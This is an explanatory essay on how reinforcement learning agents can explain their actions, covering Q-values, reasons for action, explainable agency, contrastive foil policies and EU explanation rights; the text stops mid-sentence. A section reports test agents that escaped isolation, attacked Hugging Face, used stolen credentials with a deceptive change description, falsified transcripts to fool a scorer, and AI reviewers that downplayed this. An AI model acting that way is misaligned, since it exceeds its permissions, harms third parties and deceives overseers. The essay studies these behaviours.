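# How reinforcement learning agents can explain and justify their actions to their users

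## Learned policies and the kinds of reason one can give for an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. These agents have mastered board games and video games, and engineers use them to control complex physical systems. But they learn only how to act, not how to explain their actions. A user who wants to know why an agent took an action can consult only the numbers it computes with, because it keeps no record of reasons.

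Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why learned agents act as they do. Researchers disagree about how to divide up the field. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers, found no standard taxonomy, and proposed a new one. Whether designers owe users an explanation at all is a question for the literature on explainable agency. A more basic difficulty is that a user who asks "why did it do that?" could want any of several things, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

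### What the agent learns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a number, the reward. A transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

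$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, a reward a hundred steps away counts as much as one that arrives now, and at 0 only the next reward counts.

A policy is the learned rule that maps each situation to an action (or to a set of probabilities over actions). The action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward the agent has learned to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy. An agent with good Q-values needs nothing else in order to act well, since it can simply take the action with the largest one. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use as their example of a learning algorithm Q-learning, which makes a small correction after every step:

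$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward $r$ plus the best value available in the new state) and its previous one. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference goes into the correction. The rule doesn't use the transition function. The agent learns from the transitions it experiences, and it is called model-free because when it acts it has no transition model, which would be a description, given or learned, of which state follows from each action.

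### Two routes to a goal

Suppose such an agent stands at a fork. Every step costs it 1, and the goal pays 20. The short route takes 4 steps, but with probability 0.2 it ends in a trap, at −20, instead of at the goal. The safe route takes 8 steps and always arrives. Without discounting,

$$\text{short: } -4 + 0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 8 \qquad \text{safe: } -8 + 20 = 12$$

and the trained agent takes the long way.

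The last step of the short route has a true value of 11, which is an average outcome of 12 minus a penalty of 1 for the step. With a step size of 0.1, a trip that ends at the goal raises an estimate of 11 to 11.8, and a trip that ends in the trap lowers it to 7.8. Trips that reach the goal are four times as common, so the changes cancel out on average and the estimate stays around 11. That value then passes back along the route one step at a time, as 10, then 9, then 8 at the fork. Every fall into the trap has affected the 8, but nobody can recover the falls from that number, because the agent would store the same 8 if the short route had no trap and always led to a smaller prize of 12.

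Discounting can also reverse the choice. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the final reward arrives with the last step, the short route is worth about 5.3 and the safe one about 3.9, because the reward at the end of the safe route's eight steps is discounted by more than half. The agent's preference for the safe route therefore depends partly on a setting that its designers picked, which would not appear in any description of the two routes.

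### Four answers to "why the long way?"

The most literal answer is "because the long way has a value of 12 and the short way 8". This correctly describes how the choice came about, but it leaves out everything a user is likely to care about, such as the trap, the goal and the distance.

A more helpful answer cites expected consequences, such as "because the short way ends in a trap one time in five". But the agent stores no such figure. Someone has to obtain it separately, for instance by running the policy forward in a transition model when the user asks, which gives an expectation based on simulation. The answer omits where the forecast came from and whether anything like it influenced the choice.

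The training history gives a third reason: "because a fifth of the practice trips down the short route ended in the trap, and its value sank". This correctly states a cause. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why". We explain why planets are spherical by describing how they came to be so, and why ball bearings are spherical by describing what the shape is for. The training history explains how the agent came to take the detour, but not what the detour is for. It also requires a training log, which the agent itself does not keep.

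Finally, one can argue for the route on its merits, as in "because never meeting the trap is worth four extra steps". This is a good reason to take the long route, and it would be just as good if the agent had chosen at random, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chose.

### Justifying and motivating reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a normative reason as one that favours an action, or in T. M. Scanlon's phrase "a consideration that counts in favour of" it. Such a reason is also called a justifying reason, and it applies whether or not it moved anybody to act. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which the agent acted. The same fact can be both. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that is a reason for a finance minister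 to introduce it, and it may also be her reason for doing so. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Either minister could cite child obesity in a press release that contains only true statements.

Miller applies the distinction to machines using a definition from Biran and Cotton. In their definition, a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to describe how the system reached it. The fourth answer at the fork is a justification in this sense.

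The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recognises reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated the agent. In its example, Othello is moved to kill Desdemona by her infidelity, which Iago has made up. The fact that Othello believes in the infidelity explains the killing, but he deliberates about what Desdemona has done, not about his own beliefs. "12 is more than 8" seems to be the counterpart of Othello's belief, since it is a true report of an inner state that explains the act. The user at the fork is asking for the counterpart of the infidelity, the thing in the world that the inner state was about.

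The Othello case also shows that a motivating reason can be false. If the designers removed the trap after training, the short route would be worth 16, but the agent would still have a value of 8 stored for it and would keep taking the long one. The trap would still be the best candidate for the agent's reason, even though it no longer existed.

### Whether a policy can have a reason

It is not obvious that a table of Q-values, which is a list of numbers, has reasons in any sense. Most philosophical accounts of acting for a reason require the agent at least to believe the relevant consideration, and an influential view adds that the agent must take it to count in favour of the act. Warren Quinn's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts, is a person who turns on a radio from a brute disposition and sees nothing to be said for doing so. Such a person does not seem to act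 for a reason, and a table of Q-values is similar enough to raise the same doubt.

That requirement may be too strict. Some philosophers object that animals and young children act for reasons without being able to represent their actions as good. A weaker requirement is that the agent has an internal state that carries information about the consideration, and that it would have acted differently if that state had been different. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies this kind of test to Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona if he had not believed her unfaithful. The agent at the fork only partly meets this requirement. Without the trap in training, it would have stored 16 for the short route and taken it, but nothing in the agent represents the trap in particular, as opposed to a smaller prize or a longer road.

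One response is to give up looking inside and to ascribe reasons from behaviour. People do this with each other all the time, and they will do it with machines whatever the philosophers decide: Miller cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people give artificial agents human-like traits and so expect explanations in the terms they use for human conduct. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, turned the idea into a measurement. They treat an intention as a set of states that the agent acts towards, and compare the agent's policy with the best and worst policies for getting there:

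$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}} \qquad \sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}$$

Here each $P$ is a probability of reaching the states in question. The intention-quotient $\rho$ is near 1 if the agent does almost everything it could to reach them. The scope of agency $\sigma$ measures how much the agent's choices could change that probability. If $\sigma$ is small, the method returns no verdict.

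Their test case was a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They set the thresholds for evidence of intention at 0.75 for $\rho$ and 0.5 for $\sigma$. The collision scored 0.73 and 0.18, so the car had driven almost as badly as possible, but in a situation where its driving made little difference. They then generated variants of the scene, with more or less ice, a bolder or more timid pedestrian, and the truck present or absent. Over 21 scenes the averages reached 0.84 and 0.50, which met both thresholds and so counted as evidence that the policy aimed at the collision. A second driving policy remained at about 0.53 after 100 scenes, which is inconclusive, and a third scored 0.14, which is evidence that it did not aim at the pedestrian.

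This method works even when nobody understands the policy's inner workings, but it requires an accurate model of the environment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they do not know what the agent believes. In the fork example, among policies that take one route or the other, the long-way agent reaches the goal with probability 1 and the worst policy with probability 0.8, so $\rho$ for reaching the goal is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. An agent that always turns left would get exactly the same scores if the safe route were on the left. Swapping the routes would reveal this habit, but it would not distinguish an agent that avoids traps from one that avoids, say, the red paint that always surrounds them.

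The opposing view is that a reason has to be found in the process that produced the action. This argument goes back to Donald Davidson. I may have two reasons to hoover early, that I will have no time later and that it will annoy my inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one of them. The hoovering is the same either way, so Davidson concluded that my reason is the one that caused the action. In some older artificial agents, this cause was easy to identify because programmers wrote beliefs, desires and intentions into the code, but a learned policy has no such explicitly coded states to inspect.

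Beechey and colleagues give an example in which two self-driving cars ordinarily behave the same way but decide differently. Both come to a junction with a sign that shows the direction and the distance to their destination, and both turn right. The first car uses only the direction. The second turns right if it sees either a "right" arrow or a distance of 10 miles. If the arrow is covered, the first car turns at random while the second still turns right. Beechey and colleagues measure each feature's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory. They reveal the features one at a time, note how much each raises the probability of turning right, and average over the possible orders. For the first car, the direction raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 in either order, so its value is 0.5 and the distance's is 0. For the second, whichever feature is revealed first raises the probability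 from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 0.25.

Behavioural evidence is much better when an experimenter can change what the agent sees. It still doesn't fully show how the agent chooses its actions, because somebody has to decide how the agent would act with a feature missing. The general method of Beechey and colleagues averages the policy over the states the agent tends to visit that share the same visible features. They point out that, in ordinary prediction models, this kind of averaging can give credit to a feature the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use. With this method, the red paint might get some of the credit for a decision about traps.

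The process view is probably the right standard for explanations given to an agent's users, even where nobody can fully meet it. People who ask "why" usually mean to rely on the answer next time. An ascribed reason can fit everything the agent has done so far and still mislead them if the paint and the trap no longer occur together.

### The question and the answer

The question "Why the long way?" also leaves out the alternative the user has in mind. Miller found wide agreement in the social sciences that people explain why one event happened rather than another. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. An explanation of why the fact happened rather than the foil is a contrastive explanation. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than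 turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, "because it leads to the goal" explains why the agent took the long way rather than standing still, but not why it took the long way rather than the short one, which usually leads there too.

A good foil makes explaining easier, since the explainer can leave out whatever the fact and foil share (here the goal and the cost per step). But people often leave the foil implicit. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing techniques commonly pick the closest alternative outcome that would change the model's decision, whereas a better foil would reflect what the person was thinking. For a reinforcement learning agent, the convenient choice would be the action with the second-highest Q-value, which the user may never have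 considered. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that some why-questions have no foil and ask only for a causal history. They also describe contrasts across time, which suit a learning agent. If the user wants to know why the agent now takes the long way when it took the short one last week, the training history is the best of the four answers.

Questions also differ in scope. An action explanation gives the reason the agent took one action in one state. A strategy explanation describes how the agent behaves over many steps or states and to what end, for example that it accepts delay to avoid large losses. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. The last two both call for strategy explanations.

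A post hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure produces after training or after the action. It may be accurate, but the way it is produced doesn't guarantee that. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the action, and plausible if a listener finds it convincing. At the fork, the comparison of 12 with 8 is faithful, but most users would hardly call it an explanation. An argument for the merits of the long way would convince nearly anyone. Miller points out that if the purpose of an explanation is to win trust, a less likely but more persuasive one might serve the explainer, even though the listener wanted to understand the decision. Studies in which users rate their satisfaction with an explanation therefore measure only its plausibility.

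### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

An explanation can be faithful about one thing and omit another, so it matters what it explains. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three targets of explanation. Behaviour is how the agent acts. Outcomes are the measurable consequences of its actions, such as the return it later collects. Predictions are estimates of outcomes, made by either the agent or an outside observer, using information that may differ from what the agent used to decide.

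In their illustration, a car that uses only the arrows on the signs turns right at the first junction, although the route to the left is just as long. The arrow therefore explains the car's behaviour but does not affect the outcome, which is the distance travelled. The signs also show distances, which do not affect the car's behaviour but which a passer-by could use to predict how long the journey will take. The distances would explain the passer-by's estimate, but not why the car turned.

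At the fork, the agent correctly predicts a return of 12 for the long route because training went well and the world has not changed since. If the trap is removed again, the question "what would have happened on the short way?" has two correct answers. One is the actual outcome, in which the agent would have reached the goal every time for a return of 16, and this makes the detour look senseless. The other is the return the agent learned to expect, which is still 8. That forecast is wrong, but it is the reason the agent turned away. A simulation in an up-to-date transition model would give the user 16, and the Q-values would give 8. Finding out which of the two an explanation draws on requires a case in which they differ, and a well-trained agent in an unchanged world seldom provides one.

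## The case for agents that explain themselves

An agent that recorded its reasons while deciding would save its users from reconstructing them afterwards. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, described what it would take to build one. By "explainable agency" they mean an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. They imagine a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, and a commander whose robot has abandoned an important goal for another one. They focus mainly on explanations given afterwards, such as at a debriefing where a robot summarises a mission it planned and carried out, then answers a supervisor's questions. They think this is far harder than explaining each choice as it comes up, as a recommender system does.

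### What an explainable agent needs

Langley and colleagues require four abilities of an agent that explains itself. First, it must explain the choices it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one. Second, it must report what it then did, at whatever level of detail the listener wants, and relate its actions to its goals and plans. Third, it must explain any departures from the plan and how it adapted, and on request say what would have been better in hindsight or what it would have done in other circumstances. Fourth, it must express all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, even if it uses other representations internally.

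Langley and colleagues argue that an agent needs three components to explain its actions. First, its internal representations must contain the material for an explanation, such as the options it considered while searching for a plan and the criteria for choosing among them. Second, it needs an episodic memory, a store of particular events, to keep those choices together with what happened when it carried out the plan. Third, it needs a way to find the memories relevant to a question and turn them into an answer. Langley and colleagues compare the episodic memory to the "think-aloud protocols" that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems.

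If an agent's memory holds the reasons its planner used, and the agent retrieves them correctly, its explanations will be faithful to how it chose its actions.

### Where a learned policy falls short

All of this assumes that the agent searches for plans, which means stringing possible actions together, comparing the results and rejecting some of them before it acts. The model-free agent at the fork never does this. It only compares the values of two actions, so the alternative it rejects is a single action with a value of 8, not a route it considered. It also can't report a departure from its plan. If a fallen tree blocked the long way, the agent would look up the best action for its new state, and nothing would identify this as a change of plan.

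Some of the other requirements are easier to meet. Engineers can log every state the agent visits and every action it takes. They can also give the policy a different state and see which action it outputs, which shows what the agent would have done in other circumstances more reliably than most people could answer that question about themselves.

The agent keeps no record of reasons, and adding a memory would not supply them. Suppose engineers add one that stores the state, the action values and the chosen action at every step. The entry for the fork would be accurate and complete, but it would explain the choice only by the values 12 and 8, with no mention of the trap. Langley and colleagues remark that the emphasis on statistical learning has made explanation harder to support, but they don't say how a learned policy could meet their requirements.

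One compromise is to combine learning with planning. Saulières lists three works in which a planner assembles a sequence of high-level actions and the agent learns by reinforcement how to carry out each one. Such an agent could explain its plan the way Langley and colleagues want, but it couldn't explain that way how it carries out each action.

### From expert systems to justified agency

Programs that explain their own decisions are much older than this proposal. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1970s and 1980s, encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Some of these systems recorded the chain of rules that led to a conclusion and showed it when a user asked for a justification.

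These replays were faithful, but they often left out what the user wanted to know. William Clancey described this problem in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), a study of the medical program MYCIN. One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule's author had not written that reason down, so the program could cite only the rule. A replayed rule thus has the same weakness as "12 is more than 8". In 1993 William Swartout and Johanna Moore called for more sophisticated explanation facilities, and Langley and colleagues present their proposal as an expansion of that call.

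Expert systems mostly gave advice on single decisions. The closest predecessors that acted over time were simulated soldiers and pilots. Johnson (1994) built agents for air combat, and van Lent and colleagues (2004) built agents for small military units. Both kinds recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and answered questions about what they would have done in other circumstances. But they reacted to events using knowledge their programmers had supplied, and did not make their own plans. Langley (2019) adds in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* that they could link an action to an objective but could not explain why it was preferable to another.

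In the same paper, Langley extends the proposal to social norms. An agent has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. In his example, a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital speeds, runs red lights and drives on a sidewalk, and later justifies this by saying that his friend's life mattered more than traffic law. Langley wants machines to be able to justify their actions in the same way. He hypothesizes that an agent that can explain itself and follow norms will need no other abilities to do this, since designers can treat norms as additional goals. He proposes to test this in a driving simulator by adding each ability to an agent separately and then combining them, but he reports no results.

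Langley holds that justified agency requires norms to play a part in the agent's planning, so that the reasons that justify an action are also the reasons the agent acted on. He explicitly rejects plausible rationalisations after the fact and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice".

A designer can include a penalty for running red lights in the reward, and the trained agent will probably stop at them. But training combines that penalty with the other rewards into a single value for each action, so the agent can't cite the rule as its reason for stopping.

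### What people use explanations for

Langley and colleagues expect that people will not trust autonomous agents that cannot explain themselves. But trust is only useful if the agent deserves it, so users need help deciding when to rely on the agent and when to step in. To decide this, they must predict what the agent will do, and Langley and colleagues suggest testing those predictions as a more objective measure than ratings of trust or clarity. Explaining the agent's strategy usually helps users predict its behavior better than giving a reason for one action, because a strategy covers situations that have not come up yet. The explanation should also include the agent's expectations, even when they are wrong, so that a user who knows better can overrule the agent.

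Engineers looking for a fault can cope with an explanation that is hard to read, but it has to be faithful. If the agent avoids a route because of red paint, a good argument for avoiding traps will delay finding the fault. Engineers often need the training history too, because they would have to fix the fault in training. *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, a later book, separates explainable agency from interpretable machine learning, which typically serves experts, and recommends evaluating explainable agents in studies with human subjects. Such studies can show whether an explanation helps an end user, but not whether it would lead an engineer to the fault.

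Someone who wants to learn from an agent often doesn't need a faithful explanation, because a justifying reason is enough. Suppose a Go player asks why a program made a certain move and is told that it secures the corner. If it does, the player has learned something true about Go, whether or not the program represents corners. A simulated expectation may even be better than the agent's own, provided the simulation is accurate. The best foil is the move the player would have made.

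Accountability is the most demanding of these purposes. After an agent has caused harm, people want to know what it was trying to achieve, what information it had at the time, and whether it disregarded a rule or was unaware of it. These are questions about motivating reasons, and the answers are much more credible if they come from a record made at the time. The training history matters as well, because only the people who built or deployed the agent can be held responsible. Langley looks forward to self-driving cars that defend themselves in civil suits and military robots that win courts martial, but the plaintiff in such a civil suit would presumably be suing the car's manufacturer or owner.

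### Reconstructing why OpenAI's agents acted as they did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing language-model agents on hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine researchers.

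METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and they had already worked out how to produce the right answers by other means. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, although OpenAI had set up no such check.

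Much of what the agents did would therefore seem pointless to someone who knew only how the scoring really worked. As with Othello, the explanation depends on a false belief, and the investigators could find that belief only in the agents' records. The transcripts were also relevant to responsibility, because they showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

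However, the records had gaps, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The falsifications METR found were all small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out others. Langley and colleagues did not consider this problem because they assumed that an agent's memory would be accurate. Investigators can rely on such a memory only if the agent cannot edit it.

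The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside its agreed scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR's investigators could get as far as they did because these agents write out their reasoning, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the agents actually chose their actions. If the agents had produced only actions, the investigators would have had to infer their aims from a log of what they did.

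### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. These rules do not apply when a human plays a real part in the decision.

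Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations. The article applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

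It is hard to say whether this right is already in effect. Under the EU AI Act, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that date but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for those rules. Article 86 therefore formally applies now, but the category it depends on does not exist until December 2027. Read literally, this seems to leave nobody with a usable right until then. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the classification rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly, and sets a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use.

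Whether Article 86 covers an agent trained by reinforcement learning depends on what the agent does, not how it learned to do it. The article would cover a learned policy that decided which job applicants to interview, but not one that plays games or steers a warehouse robot, because nobody uses that policy's output to make decisions about people. It also exempts critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic, where an engineer might well want a learned controller. Article 86 therefore doesn't cover most of the agents that researchers have tried to explain.

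Even where Article 86 applies, it may not require the deployer to explain the agent's own reasons. A deployer might comply by stating that the system gave an applicant a low score and that the score counted for more than the interview. This would explain the organisation's decision but not how the system reached the score.

### Objections

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should make important decisions with models they can read, instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features.

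Rudin's argument is a good one against some of the work on reinforcement learning. It applies to all 34 works that Saulières counts in which a readable model, such as a decision tree, is trained to imitate an opaque policy. He also counts 54 works in which the agent learns a readable policy from the start, as rules, trees, equations or a hierarchy of subtasks, though not all of these works aim at explanation. Langley would presumably agree with Rudin, since he too wants agents that make their decisions transparently.

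But a readable policy doesn't necessarily answer the user's question. "At the fork, take the long way" is easy to read and accurately describes what the agent does, but it leaves out the trap, because a rule that maps situations to actions need not include the consequences of those actions. Following Rudin's advice would remove the need to guess the rule, but someone would still have to explain its purpose.

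Another objection is that people don't know their own reasons either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about why people do things, and are right only when the theory happens to fit. If we accept such explanations from each other, it may seem unfair to demand better ones from machines.

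Langley concedes that people's reports on their decisions are "seldom perfect", but thinks they often give important insight. A stronger reply is that the stocking experiment is a reason to check explanations, and that machines are easier to check than people. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the error only because they had arranged the stockings, whereas an engineer can put the same agent in the same state many times and change one thing at a time. But a system that has learned from human descriptions which reasons usually go with which actions could make the shoppers' mistake, and its answers would sound just as sensible.

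One worry is that a convincing explanation will make people trust an agent more than they should. METR's investigation contains an example, although the readers were AI agents. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the reading to these agents, which often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocuous description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. The reviewers were copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, so human readers might have been less sympathetic.

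Langley and colleagues are open to this objection because they include the trust an agent inspires among the measures of a good explanation. An agent that always gave soothing answers would do well on that measure. Their other test, whether people can predict what the agent will do next, is harder to pass with soothing answers alone, especially if experimenters include situations in which the agent fails.

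## A grid-world agent that explains itself by simulating consequences

A description of a learned agent's habits can give people a starting point for predicting what it will do. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that describes robots' habits and answers questions from the people who work alongside them. It works both for controllers that programmers wrote as explicit conditions and for those that robots learned by reinforcement. The system first turns the controller's numerical inputs into yes-or-no statements, using a trained classifier for each statement. It then searches for combinations of statements that tend to occur with a particular action.

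Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, found two faults in this approach. The list of combinations becomes too long to follow in larger problems, and the descriptions cover what the agent does in which conditions, but not why. They wanted the agent to explain its actions by their expected consequences, and to compare these with the consequences of whatever alternative the user had in mind.

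### Translating the grid into a user's terms

In the example, the agent starts at the bottom left of a small grid and has to reach the top right. Part of the grid contains traps and a monster that moves towards the agent as soon as the agent enters that area. Every move carries a small penalty, which is slightly larger for forest tiles. Stepping into a trap or next to the monster ends the run with a large penalty, and reaching the goal earns a large reward. Moves occasionally don't go in the intended direction.

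The agent's input consists of its coordinates and whether a forest, a trap or the monster is on an adjacent tile. It has no concept of a monster trying to stop it. The monster and the traps carry the same penalty, so a low action value would not show whether a trap or the monster lay ahead.

The first step is therefore to translate states and outcomes into terms a user would recognise. One function maps each state to descriptions such as being next to a wall or inside the forest. Another gives the probability that an action in such a state leads to the goal, a trap, the monster or the forest. Developers choose these concepts and can train classifiers to recognise them while the agent is still exploring. They also mark each outcome as good or bad, so the explanation can present it accordingly.

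The agent never uses the translation. It learns from the original states and rewards, so developers can add the explanations to any reinforcement learning algorithm without changing what the agent learns. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore class the method as post hoc and "model-agnostic", meaning that it does not depend on the kind of model it explains. However, the explanations can only use the vocabulary the developers chose. Suppose an agent has learned to avoid the red paint around traps, and the developers have trained a classifier for traps but none for paint. The explanation will then always mention traps instead of paint. The developers also label the consequences as good or bad, although van der Waa and colleagues wanted users to learn how the agent rates them. That would require looking up the agent's own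 values for the simulated states, which van der Waa and colleagues also suggest.

### Turning the question into a policy

Van der Waa and colleagues imagine a user asking why the agent goes up and then right, rather than going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The user's alternative is incomplete as a set of instructions, since it doesn't cover what to do after an accidental move or once the agent has gone up. A simulation needs an action for every state it might reach. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore build a foil policy, a complete policy that favours the course of action in the question, by adding a preference term to the learned action values:

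$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the values the agent learned, and $Q_I$ gives a bonus to the actions the user asked about. In the example, "right" gets the bonus until the classifier detects a wall on the right, and then "up" gets it. The bonus has to be large enough to raise the value of the user's action above that of the learned one. At the fork, where the long way has a value of 12 and the short way 8, the short way would need a bonus of more than 4 if the user asked about it. The agent then applies its usual rule for selecting actions to $Q_f$ instead of $Q_t$.

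The preference fades as the simulated agent moves away from the state in which the user asked the question. Its weight is

$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the preference fades. With $\sigma = 2$, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.02 at distance 4. Van der Waa and colleagues advise simulating at least $3\sigma$ steps, which is six here. By distance 6 almost nothing remains of the preference, and the agent is following its learned policy again.

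They chose a foil policy over forcing the agent to follow the user's instructions exactly, because the agent can then still take a different action where that brings more reward in the long run, and because the simulation is closer to the agent's real behaviour. It shows the user roughly what would happen if the agent started out the user's way and then carried on as it normally does.

That may not be the user's question. Suppose the agent at the fork can turn around. After one step down the short way, going on is worth 9, but going back is worth 11 (the 12 for the long way, minus a step). If the preference has faded too much by then, the simulated agent turns back, takes the long way and never comes near the trap. The user would learn that the alternative wastes two steps, which is true of that foil policy but doesn't explain why the agent avoids the short way. A larger $\sigma$ would prevent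 this, but someone has to choose its value.

The size of the bonus raises a more technical problem. Van der Waa and colleagues train $Q_I$ in simulation, with this reward for the user's action $a_f$ in place of the learned action $a_t$:

$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\lambda_f}{\lambda}\, w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

The margin $\epsilon$ is meant to make the agent choose the user's action, $\lambda_f$ is the discount factor for the preference, and $\lambda$ is the discount factor for the original agent. As printed, the formula does not seem to work. The square brackets compare immediate rewards, and at the fork both first steps give a reward of −1, so the bonus would be zero even though the stored values differ by 4. If the user's action had the worse immediate reward, the bonus would be negative. Setting $\lambda_f$ to 0, which is supposed to make the agent stick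 to the user's action, also reduces the bonus to zero. The surrounding text makes the intention clear enough, but anyone who wanted to use the method would have to fix the formula. A bonus based on the difference between the learned values would work better.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a simpler foil. It also compares the agent's expected path with one based on what the user expected, but as Saulières describes it, the simulation takes the user's proposed action or actions and then returns control to the learned policy, with no fading. Other methods start from a result instead of a user's suggestion. According to *BXRL* (2026), COUNTERPOL finds the smallest change to a policy that would achieve a chosen return, which suits an engineer who wants to know what change would improve performance.

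### Simulating both policies and reporting the difference

The program then uses a transition model to simulate the learned policy and the foil policy from the same state. If the developers don't have a transition model, they can train a separate model to predict the next state. The program translates the states and actions along each path into the user's terms and inserts them into a sentence template. The completed explanation lists the situations the agent will meet and the good and bad outcomes they will lead to.

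Because moves can go wrong, the same policy can produce different paths. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest either taking the most probable transition at every step, which gives a single path, or building a Markov chain, a map of the possible states with the probabilities of moving between them. The choice matters more than they acknowledge. At the fork, the short route reaches the goal four times out of five, so its most probable path contains no trap. A program that compared single paths would report that both routes reach the goal and that the short one takes half as long, and the user would reasonably conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

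The last step is to remove what the two policies have in common. Suppose, to simplify, that going up and then right leads through the forest to the goal, and that going right and then up ends in a trap. One option is the relative complement, which keeps only the outcomes that belong to the learned policy:

$$\{\text{forest},\text{goal}\} \setminus \{\text{trap}\} = \{\text{forest},\text{goal}\}$$

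This omits the trap, which is the main thing wrong with the user's suggestion. The symmetric difference keeps the outcomes that belong to either policy but not to both:

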